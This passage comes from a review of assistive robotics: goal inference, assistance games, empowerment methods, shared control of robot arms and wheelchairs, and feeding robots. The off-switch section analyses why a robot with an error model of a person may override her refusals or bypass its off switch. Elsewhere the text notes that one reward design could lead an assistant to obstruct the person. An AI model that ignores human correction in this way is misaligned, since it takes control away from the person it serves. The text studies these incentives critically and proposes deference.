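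The guarantees also depend on the declared limits being high enough. If someone had assumed the man's memory was better and set his limit at 0.5, the method would have ruled out the possibility that he wanted to take all his tablets.

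## Deciding whether to help, ask or wait

A robot may never find out whether the man who misses his tablets is forgetful or queasy, but it still has to decide what to do at breakfast. A 0.7 probability that someone wants help is a good reason to open a door for them but not to put a spoon in their mouth. So besides its posterior, the robot needs an estimate of how much good each action would do if its reading is right, and how much harm if it's wrong.

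### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose a woman has stopped halfway through making soup, and a robot could finish it for her. In this invented example, finishing the soup is worth 10 if she wants that and −15 if she doesn't, because it uses up food she was saving. Waiting is worth 0. Asking subtracts 2 from the outcome's value because it interrupts her, and the robot then does what she says. The probability that she wants the help is p.

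| Action | Value if she wants help | Value if she doesn't | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | −15 | 25p − 15 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if her answers are always right | 8 | −2 | 10p − 2 |
| Ask, if her answers are right 80% of the time | 6 | −5 | 11p − 5 |

If her answers are always right, the robot should wait when p is below 0.20, ask when p is between 0.20 and about 0.87, and help without asking when p is higher. If the robot couldn't ask, it would switch from waiting to helping at 0.60.

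The value of information is what an answer adds on average, before subtracting the penalty for asking. An answer has value only if it might change what the robot does. At p = 0.60, helping and waiting are both worth 0 on average, and a reliable answer would add 6. At p = 0.95, helping is already worth 8.75, and a reliable answer would add only 0.75, which is less than the penalty for asking.

Now suppose the woman has had a stroke that affects her speech, and her answers match her wishes only 80% of the time. Asking is then best only between about 0.45 and 0.71. If her answers were right two-thirds of the time or less, asking would never be best.

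So a robot that follows this calculation asks fewer questions of the people who have the most trouble communicating. At p = 0.75, it would ask a fluent speaker, but it would finish this woman's soup without asking and be wrong one time in four. At p = 0.40, it would still ask a fluent speaker, but it would leave this woman alone despite a 40% chance that she wants help. She may also find it harder to object afterwards.

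The arithmetic is correct for these figures, so the remedy is to change them. A slower question, with pictures to point at, might carry a penalty of 3 and get the right answer 95% of the time. Asking would then be best between about 0.37 and 0.76. The robot should also check its estimate of how reliable her answers are. If it wrongly estimates that they are right only 60% of the time, it will never ask and so never collect the answers that could correct the estimate.

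Some unreliable answers are biased in one direction. The man with the tablets says yes 90% of the time when he means it and, out of politeness, half the time when he doesn't. With the values in the table, asking him would be best only at probabilities between about 0.58 and 0.65. A question he can't answer with a polite yes, such as which of two things he would like, might be much more useful.

### The assistance game

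The soup example involves one decision, but real help takes many steps, and the person usually reacts to what the robot does. The standard framework for this is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game has two players, a person and a robot, and proceeds as follows.

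1. The game draws a starting situation, s, and a set of reward parameters, θ, which describe what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. Both players look at the situation and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ).
4. The situation changes, and they choose again.

The robot always aims to get as much reward as possible for the person. If it copied the person's reward function directly, then after learning from their mornings that they want coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself rather than for them.

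Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which the robot's choice depends only on the current situation and its posterior over θ. The game then reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a planner can't see part of the situation and chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. The robot can therefore treat asking a question like any other action, without a special rule, and ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

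The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that initially considered all preferences equally likely and saw her do this would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each and the robot infers that she likes both about equally, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

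This depends on the two players understanding each other, and the best pair of strategies assumes they could coordinate before the game. The game also assumes that θ never changes and that the person knows θ, so it cannot represent someone who changes her mind about lunch. It does not supply a human model either. In a forum post, *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) counts human error among the problems this approach leaves unsolved.

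The games are also hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* reports that planning over everything the robot might come to believe is still too slow to do while a person waits, but its own method exactly solves problems in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and both learn. Its algorithms run quickly and, over time, guarantee an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about the limits of computation is false.

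### Filling the gaps in an instruction

People often leave out part of what they want when they ask for help. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that combines what a person says with what she does. In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

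CLIPS models the human as someone who makes a plan for both herself and the robot. She carries out her own part, with errors that follow the noisy-choice formula, and may mention a few steps of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how likely such a person would be to act as she did, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words for steps in the plan. The assistant combines these two likelihoods by Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each goal is.

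The assistant must leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. Otherwise it could treat its inaction so far as part of her plan and conclude that she has a goal she needs no help with.

It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the remaining cost under each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. This can produce sensible help even when the goal is unclear. In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both gems she might want, so the assistant unlocks that one. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and the assistant fetches both.

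Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles, each with four possible goals, and 25 simulated household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only her actions. It shows the average probability of the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to that of CLIPS.

| Evidence used | True goal, gem puzzles | True goal, household | Plan length, gem puzzles | Plan length, household |
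|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

An assistant that took the instructions literally needed plans about 1.5 times as long as CLIPS's. One hundred people also saw the gem puzzles and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Across the puzzles, CLIPS's inferences correlated with the average human answer at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that could read images, gave the true goal a probability of 0.29.

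The bottom row of the table matters for people who can't speak, because their actions are often the only evidence a robot has of what they want. In these puzzles, the person had usually done little before the assistant had to choose. Four equally likely goals would each have a probability of 0.25 before she did anything.

CLIPS can't ask a question. It evaluates each action as though the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, so asking never seems worthwhile. In the soup example, such a robot would consider only the first two rows of the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning that accounts for what the robot could learn, which would let it ask for clarification. They also tested helpfulness with a simulated person who cooperated with the assistant. The program considered every possible goal, which is feasible for 12 goals but not for thousands.

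### Building a house with more possible plans than anyone could list

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and the assistant can't see the plan. The house fits in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. This gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Each correct step, such as placing the right block or removing a wrong one, earns a point, and each incorrect step loses one.

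A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Extra incentives raised its share of the house only to about 7%. One of these incentives rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building.

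The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the block at every position and the person's next action. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200.

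They also compared eight human models. Two near-optimal models, one of which approximated noisy choice, predicted real people's actions badly and built much too fast. They finished at least 99% of the house on average in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted single actions well but finished at most 41% of the house, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a model that imitated people and also planned ahead. It finished 75%, and assistants trained with it worked well with most of the other models.

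In a study, real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it would break the others in that row.

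These players had a blueprint on the screen, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Anyone could undo a wrong block in one action. The study shows that a robot can plan with an enormous number of possible goals, but it doesn't test help for someone who is confused about the goal, or help that can't be undone.

### Why an error model gives reasons to override

Breaking a block is a clear correction, and AssistanceZero's assistant benefits from following it. But under every model of human error, some corrections are mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how this affects a robot's reasons for accepting corrections.

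Suppose a robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always chooses what is best for her, proposing is never worse than the other two options, because she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

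This reason is weaker when the person makes errors. Suppose a feeding robot is 90% sure a woman wants her lunch, and wanted help is worth 10 and unwanted help −15, as before. Feeding her without letting her refuse is worth 7.5 on average. If asking carries no penalty, letting her decide is worth 9 when she never errs and 9 − 10.5e when she gives the wrong response with probability e. So if her error rate in the robot's human model is above one in seven, the robot gets a higher score by ignoring her.

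Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve:

incentive to let her decide = σ² × k − |μ| × c

- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, which is larger when it is less sure.
- k measures how strongly her decision depends on what is good for her.
- μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value.
- c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess.

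The second term is the robot's expected loss if she pressed the switch at random. The first term is small when the robot is confident and rates her judgement as poor, and such a robot will bypass her if it estimates that the action is good.

Sometimes this is the right result. For example, they argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. A robot that used one error rate for everything a person does would miss this distinction, and might ignore what a woman with a tremor says about her lunch.

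A robot that was very unsure of everything would have more reason to defer, but it would be useless because it couldn't tell which action to propose. This problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot needs some uncertainty to leave the off switch alone. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, since the robot in the lunch example is unsure and still does better by ignoring the person.

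Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They prove that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on them can do better than one that always obeys. With enough experience, the robot that infers her preferences follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more this robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

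These proofs assume the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues then tested robots whose models left out some of the things a person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a woman tells her robot to leave the washing-up because she likes doing it with her daughter. If the robot's model includes clean dishes and rest but not time with her daughter, the robot can explain her order only as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

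An incorrect rationality parameter did not harm a robot that chose whichever preferences made the orders most likely, but it did affect a robot that also used a prior, as most care robots would.

A robot that feeds the woman without letting her refuse also gets no further evidence of how often her refusals are right, so it won't notice when overriding her is a mistake.

### Leaving the person a say

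Milli and colleagues advise making robots err on the side of obedience. They propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. A robot that relies on the likelihood alone should nearly always find that it would have, because some set of preferences would usually make the order sensible. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model probably leaves out something the person cares about, so it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when its model was incomplete, and just as well when it wasn't.

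A designer could apply the same idea to refusals and have the robot treat "stop" as a command, whatever the posterior probability that it was a slip. Some refusals will be slips, but a robot that stops by mistake can usually offer the spoon again in ten minutes. This doesn't work for emergencies, such as a pan on fire, so the designer would have to list the exceptions.

One way to write that list is to get the person's consent in advance. A woman who knows she forgets to turn off the stove could tell the robot to do it even if she later waves the robot away. The robot would then be overriding her on the basis of her own instructions rather than its estimate of her competence. But she may have changed her mind since then, so the robot still has to decide whether a refusal is a lapse or a new wish. Consent works best when it covers a narrow set of actions and she can easily withdraw it when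 she is calm.

Unwanted help does less harm when the person can undo it. If the robot only opens a cabinet door, which the person can close again, unwanted help might be worth −2 instead of −15. With the other values unchanged, helping then beats waiting whenever p is above about 0.17, and asking is never best, because the question is as bad as the mistake. But a robot that helps at p = 0.20 is wrong four times in five and could become a nuisance, so the −2 has to include the annoyance of having doors open all day. The robot should need much stronger evidence before feeding someone or giving them a tablet, because neither can be undone.

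The calculations so far score only whether the woman gets the lunch she wants. They give no weight to autonomy itself, so feeding her without letting her decide counts as harmless if she happened to be hungry. Most people would disagree. If the designer subtracts 3 whenever the robot acts without letting her decide, the error rate at which it starts to ignore her rises from one in seven to three in seven. A designer who thinks no good outcome makes up for being fed against one's will would rule the action out. The choice of 3, or of an absolute rule, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the robot can't learn it by watching her eat.

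### Helping without inferring a goal

A robot could also avoid much of this problem by making it easier for people to do whatever they want. The man with the magazines can do more with the cabinet doors open, whether or not he wants to put anything inside. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a method based on empowerment, a measure of how much someone can affect their surroundings. In simple cases:

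empowerment = log(number of distinguishable situations the person could reach)

In their illustration, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two lead to the same place. If the robot opens the fourth door and one of those two, she has every option she can use, so opening the others adds nothing.

The empowerment method was tested in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal. In the harder version, there were blocks on all four sides. A robot that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. If neither candidate was right, the person reached the goal only 55% of the time. If the robot treated every square as a candidate, the person reached it 50% of the time. The empowerment method always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

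Goal inference sometimes failed because the robot put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither of them moved again. A robot that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander* with a program that could adjust their commands but couldn't see the landing site. They roughly approximated empowerment by the spread of places the craft could end up, which was quicker to calculate. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a program trained partly to increase this spread, and 17% of the time with one trained only on successful landings. The first program mostly kept the craft slow and steady. But if the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing,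 because a landed craft has few places left to go.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's usual actions affect what happens later, rather than how much her best possible actions could. The assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing what the person has just done. The more this knowledge improves the prediction, the more influence she has, and the assistant earns reward for increasing that improvement.

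The researchers tested it with a simulated cook in the video game *Overcooked*, where two players prepare dishes together. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
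| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

They tested no real people. They also prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward. But the proof assumes that a person is equally likely to value any situation and could eventually reach all of them. The first assumption fails in a real kitchen, where people are much more likely to want the magazines in the cabinet than in the sink.

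Many ordinary goals reduce a person's options, and an assistant that only maximises empowerment may work against them. The 2024 paper gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Someone who locks the front door and goes to bed also has fewer options than someone who stays up with the door open. Increasing empowerment can also be unsafe, for example by unlocking the medicine cupboard.

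*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens, so that different actions by the bystander lead to the same result. In a shared kitchen, for example, a robot that clears the worktop for a resident might keep moving his wife's ingredients out of her reach.

Du and colleagues accept that goal inference works better when the robot knows the possible goals and there are few of them, and they suggest combining the two methods. The soup example shows where the combination could help most. Suppose the robot can also put the stock and a spoon within the woman's reach, so that she can get on with the soup or leave it without having to find the words. This is worth 6 if she wants help and −1 if she doesn't. If her answers are always right, it is the best action when p is between about 0.14 and 0.33,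 and asking is still best from about 0.33 to 0.87. If her answers are right only 80% of the time, putting things within reach is better than asking at any level of uncertainty, and it is the best action overall when p is between about 0.14 and 0.78.

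## Robot arms and wheelchairs that correct a user's input

Shared control, also known as shared autonomy, combines a user's commands with the robot's own to move one device, such as a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that someone uses to eat. The robot has to choose a movement many times a second, so it can't ask the user about each one.

The controls are part of the difficulty, because describing a robot hand's position and orientation takes six numbers and a joystick supplies only two at a time. The user has to switch between modes, for example one that slides the hand across the table and another that raises and turns it. Someone who uses a single switch or steers with muscle signals may control even fewer at once. It is therefore normal for a user's command to point slightly away from the mug she wants. Her own hand may have slipped, or she may be correcting one part of the movement before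 she switches modes to correct the rest.

Engineers have worked for decades on machines that fill in the missing parts of a user's input. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) trace the idea to a 1963 design for handling radioactive material, in which the machine could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise.

### From a push on the joystick to a movement

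Most systems that infer a goal repeat the same loop.

1. The user gives a command.
2. For each object she might want, the robot calculates how likely that command would be if she wanted it. It then updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.
3. The robot works out how it would move if it were in charge.
4. It combines that movement with hers and moves the arm.
5. They both see where the arm is now, and she gives another command.

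The second step usually relies on the noisy-choice model. In a simple version, the robot takes the path so far, adds the shortest way on to an object, and compares the total with the shortest way there from the start:

P(path so far | goal) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + lowest remaining cost)) / exp(−lowest cost from the start)

For example, suppose a bottle is 30 cm from where the hand started and a box is 50 cm away. After moving 20 cm, the hand is 25 cm from the bottle and 31 cm from the box. This would be a 15 cm detour on the way to the bottle but only 1 cm on the way to the box. If each centimetre of detour lowers the path's log-likelihood by 0.2, the path favours the box by about 16 to 1, although the bottle is closer.

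Like CLIPS, the assistant that combined words with actions, the robot has to leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) points out that the robot would otherwise steer towards the bottle, count that movement as evidence that she wanted the bottle, and become more and more confident.

Dragan and Srinivasa also found that people don't always take short paths. Some users moved one joint at a time to make the task easier. A robot that expects short paths can wrongly infer that these users want something else.

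### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa describe many kinds of assistance with one formula, which they call policy blending:

movement = (1 − α)U + αP

U is where the user's command would take the arm next, P is where the robot predicts it should go, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. (This α is not the rationality parameter.)

A higher α lets the robot correct larger mistakes by the user, but it also makes the robot's mistakes harder for her to correct. Suppose U and P are the places where the user and the robot are aiming, α is fixed, and the hand has to arrive within 2 cm of a mug. If the robot aims correctly, the user can be 4 cm off and still succeed when α is 0.5, and 8 cm off when α is 0.75. But if the robot is aiming for a jug 30 cm to the right of the mug, then to reach the mug she has to aim 30 cm to its left when α is 0.5, and 90 cm to its left when α is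 0.75.

So α should depend on how confident the robot is. One simple measure of confidence uses only d, the distance to the predicted goal:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The robot has no confidence beyond a distance D. If D is 40 cm, confidence rises from 0.25 at 30 cm to 0.75 at 10 cm. This measure is crude, because the robot can become more confident about the jug when the hand passes close to it on the way to the mug.

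Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of setting α with eight students, who steered a robot arm by moving their bodies. With "timid" help, the robot assisted more as its confidence increased but never took over fully, while with "aggressive" help it took over once its confidence passed a threshold. In some trials the researchers told the robot which of two objects the student was reaching for. In others the robot guessed that it was the nearer one, and this guess was always wrong at first.

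Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess by the robot added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help was slower overall, largely because it did badly after a wrong guess, but it was faster for every student when the task was hard and the guess was right. The researchers estimated that aggressive help would be faster overall only if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time.

That figure comes from students who noticed the robot's wrong movements and quickly pulled the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. Someone with weak or slow movements would find this harder, so the robot would probably need to be right more often for aggressive help to be worthwhile for them.

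The students mostly preferred the help that let them finish faster. But when the task was easy and the robot's guess was right, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements without realising that it had taken over. The later journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

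### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that first predicts a goal and then blends gives little help while several goals are equally likely. Javdani and colleagues point out that on a cluttered table it may never be sure of one goal. Their method, hindsight optimisation, instead chooses the movement that is best on average across all the goals, as CLIPS does:

expected cost of a movement = Σ P(goal) × cost of that movement and the rest of the task for that goal

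Suppose two mugs are 30 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the user is equally likely to want either. Each mug is 31.6 cm away. If the hand moves 10 cm forward, both distances fall to 22.4 cm. If it moves 10 cm left, the average distance rises to 33.0 cm. The robot should therefore move forward, even though it can't yet tell which mug the user wants. Once the hand is directly between the mugs, no movement brings it closer to both, and the robot has to wait until the user's commands favour one.

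The method also shares CLIPS's limitation that the robot never acts to find out more about what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for shared control, because the user keeps giving commands anyway and would probably find questions frustrating. The method penalizes the robot for departing from the user's command, so the robot doesn't simply take over.

Ten people, all with experience of robotics, took part in a study comparing hindsight optimisation with predict-then-blend. They used two joysticks to guide a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, reaching for each object once with each method. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster and needed significantly less joystick input, and its advantage was larger on trials that took longer with predict-then-blend.

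When someone knocked an object over or closed the hand too early, which happened twice with each method, the researchers discarded the data and repeated the trial. The times therefore describe only successful grasps and don't show how well either method helps someone recover from a failure.

### Faster help that people liked less

Participants in that study knew that hindsight optimisation was faster, but they still tended to prefer blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). When they rated how much they would like to use each method, blending scored 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people liked blending more, but it also found no evidence that they preferred hindsight optimisation for its speed.

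Their comments suggest why. They felt more in control with blending, which let them move the arm themselves until it was close to an object, whereas hindsight optimisation moved the arm from the start. One person disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own, and another said it moved unexpectedly. People who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements, probably because it was taking a route they didn't want. One person who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary.

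Some of this might change with practice, as a few participants said. But the researchers had also chosen which objects to pick up, so participants had little to lose by giving the robot control. At home, a person may want to move slowly, take a route that avoids the newspaper, or change her mind.

Earlier studies also gave mixed results. In a study led by Dae-Jin Kim, people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control of a robot arm to an autonomous mode, although Javdani and colleagues note that the two modes took about the same time. In another study, users facing a complex simulated task preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to task difficulty, since autonomy saved much more time on the complex task.

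One approach is to let users decide how much help they get. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people with and without spinal cord injuries use voice commands to adjust how they and the system shared control. This is useful because a robot that can measure how long a task takes still can't measure how much a user values doing it herself.

Averaging a wheelchair user's steering with the chair's own can cause a collision that either would have avoided alone. Suppose a user steers 30 degrees left to avoid a post, and the chair's plan is to go 30 degrees right. With equal shares of control, the chair goes straight into the post. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang et al., 2021) describes a method that blends where the user wants to go next with where the chair plans to go next, instead of blending their motor commands (policy blending).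 In the paper's wheelchair study, goal blending was significantly more responsive than policy blending, and users were more satisfied with it.

### Learning corrections without a list of goals

Methods that infer a user's goal usually require a model of how the device moves, a set of possible goals and a model of how the user behaves when she wants each one. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that requires none of these.

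Their program treats the user's command as one more sensor reading, alongside the position and speed of the device. A neural network learns to predict the reward for each possible action from these readings. Part of the reward is general, such as a penalty for crashing. The rest comes from the user, who might press a button at the end of each attempt to report whether it succeeded. If she always pulls the joystick too far left but reports success when the device goes straight, the network can learn to compensate without a separate model of what she wants or what she thinks the controls do.

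The program then discards every action whose value is below a threshold and takes the remaining action closest to the user's command. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a doorway and the threshold is 6. The user steers 20 degrees left, which has a value of 2 because the chair would hit the frame. Turning 10 degrees left has a value of 7, and going straight has a value of 9. The program turns 10 degrees left, even though going straight has a higher value. Reddy and colleagues designed it this way because people steer by watching what their commands do, and their commands get worse if the device often doesn't follow them.

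The user can adjust the threshold, which determines how many of her mistakes the program leaves uncorrected. Unlike a blended action, the resulting action is always good enough, provided the program's values are right.

Reddy and colleagues tested the program with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander* and four flying a real drone. It substantially improved their success and reduced crashes, though the researchers call the work a proof of concept. The success button also provides evidence of whether the result was what the user wanted, which behaviour alone can't. But the program needs many attempts to learn, so the researchers suggest training it in simulation first. Someone who can't reliably report success couldn't teach it this way.

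Later methods changed parts of this arrangement. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) combines assistance with a learned set of simpler controls. *SARI* (2022) uses repeated interactions with the user, and *To the Noise and Back* (2023) uses diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators. Fu and colleagues' 2026 system returned to explicit goals but used a language model to suggest them.

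Engineers have also begun to blend joystick commands with movements that large pretrained models generate from camera images and instructions. The robot does most of the task, and the user corrects it in situations that its training didn't cover.

### When a correction is a new wish

A user who pushes the joystick away from the robot's path may be correcting the robot, making a mistake, or pursuing a new goal. Many shared-control models leave out the possibility of a new goal. In Javdani and colleagues' model, for example, the arm's position changes but the goal stays the same throughout the task.

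Benjamin Newman, who studied assistive robots as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people's goals change. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's notice of his thesis proposal, he found evidence of this in a case study of people working with a robot arm. In the notice's example, people setting a table may change their goals because of who is coming to dinner, what they are currently able to do, or a whim. The robot's help can also change a person's goal. For example, a woman reaching for a mug may decide on a glass when the robot happens to bring her hand close to it. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, notes that preferences collected beforehand miss changes that arise during the collaboration.

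A fixed-goal model is as slow to detect a new goal as an abandoned one. Suppose it receives ten commands a second, and each favours the object the user is steering towards over the other by 1.2 to 1. If the user steers towards the mug for three seconds and then towards the glass, the model needs another three seconds to return to even odds, and the robot may pull towards the mug for much of that time.

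The robot can do better by allowing for a change of goal, as in the model of lapsed goals. If it assumes a 1% chance before each command that she has switched, the odds for the mug level off at about 20 to 1, and 13 commands towards the glass are enough to make the glass more likely. But a tremor that pushes the joystick the wrong way for over a second could also switch the robot's prediction.

Gaze could help to distinguish a slip from a new goal. Newman's dataset records where people looked, how they moved the joystick and how the arm moved while a robot assisted them. It includes cases where people glanced between different parts of the scene while the arm was moving. If someone looks at the glass before she steers towards it, a new goal is more likely than a slip. But gaze is also ambiguous, since she may be checking that the arm won't knock the glass over.

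### When a push changes too much

Some users can correct a robot by pushing its arm. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance, giving way like a spring and then returning to their original path. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, as Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains.

In their method, the robot scores a path by its features, such as its height above the table and how much it tilts a cup. A push bends the planned path, and the robot treats the bent path as the one the person prefers. In terms of rewards, it then changes the weight of each feature:

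new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

A push is hard to interpret because it usually changes several features at once. Suppose a woman pushes the arm down because it is carrying her cup too high, and her push also tilts the cup by 10 degrees. The formula increases the reward for tilting the cup as well as for keeping it low, as if she wanted both, so the robot may spill her tea.

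In follow-up work by Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot learns about only one feature from each push. If it correctly infers that the user meant to change the height, it ignores any change in tilt. A user who meant to change two features may have to push twice. The robot could also choose the wrong feature. This is most likely to matter for someone whose pushes have the same side effect every time, for example because she can reach the arm only from one side. Random side effects would tend to cancel out over many pushes, but hers would look like a consistent preference.

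Ten people tested the original method in tasks such as keeping a cup upright and moving the arm around a laptop. The learning robot performed better than one that only gave way, and it took participants less time and effort. They also thought it understood their preferences better. But the researchers had decided in advance what the robot should learn, so the study doesn't test whether the method can infer preferences that only the user knows.

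### Feeding robots and the sense of control

Apart from the two projects that involved people with spinal cord injuries, the arm studies described here mostly relied on students, people with robotics experience or other participants with no reported disability. So did the 2026 reaching trials by Fu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. These studies can show that a method handles bad commands, but not that it suits someone who has a tremor or needs the arm at every meal.

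In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from trials of two feeding robots that respond to what people do naturally instead of waiting for commands. The first, WAFFLE, uses glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up chewing and speech. The robot pauses while the person is busy and continues when they seem ready for another bite. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two people with motor impairments tried it alone and in company, and compared it with a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that offered food at fixed intervals.

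The second, CRAFTT, tracks the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the spoon approaches and how close it comes. Twenty-six people without motor impairments compared it with a robot that didn't adapt.

Many participants said they felt in control even though they gave no commands. Among comments on the robot's responsiveness, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT linked a sense of control to the robot reacting to them. One of the two participants with motor impairments said, "I'm in control of the meal." All 11 comments about workload said the robots reduced it. But one participant had to monitor WAFFLE when it failed to detect that they were still chewing.

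These results may help explain the complaints about hindsight optimisation. People seem to feel in control when they can see that the robot's movements depend on what they do, whether or not they are holding a joystick. The evidence is limited because only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, one researcher classified the comments for each robot, and some of the researchers had helped build the systems.

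Users can also feel more in control than they are. WAFFLE estimates when someone is ready for another bite, but a person who has stopped chewing may have had enough to eat, so they still need a clear way to refuse the spoon.

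## Unfinished everyday tasks in dementia care, homes and workplaces

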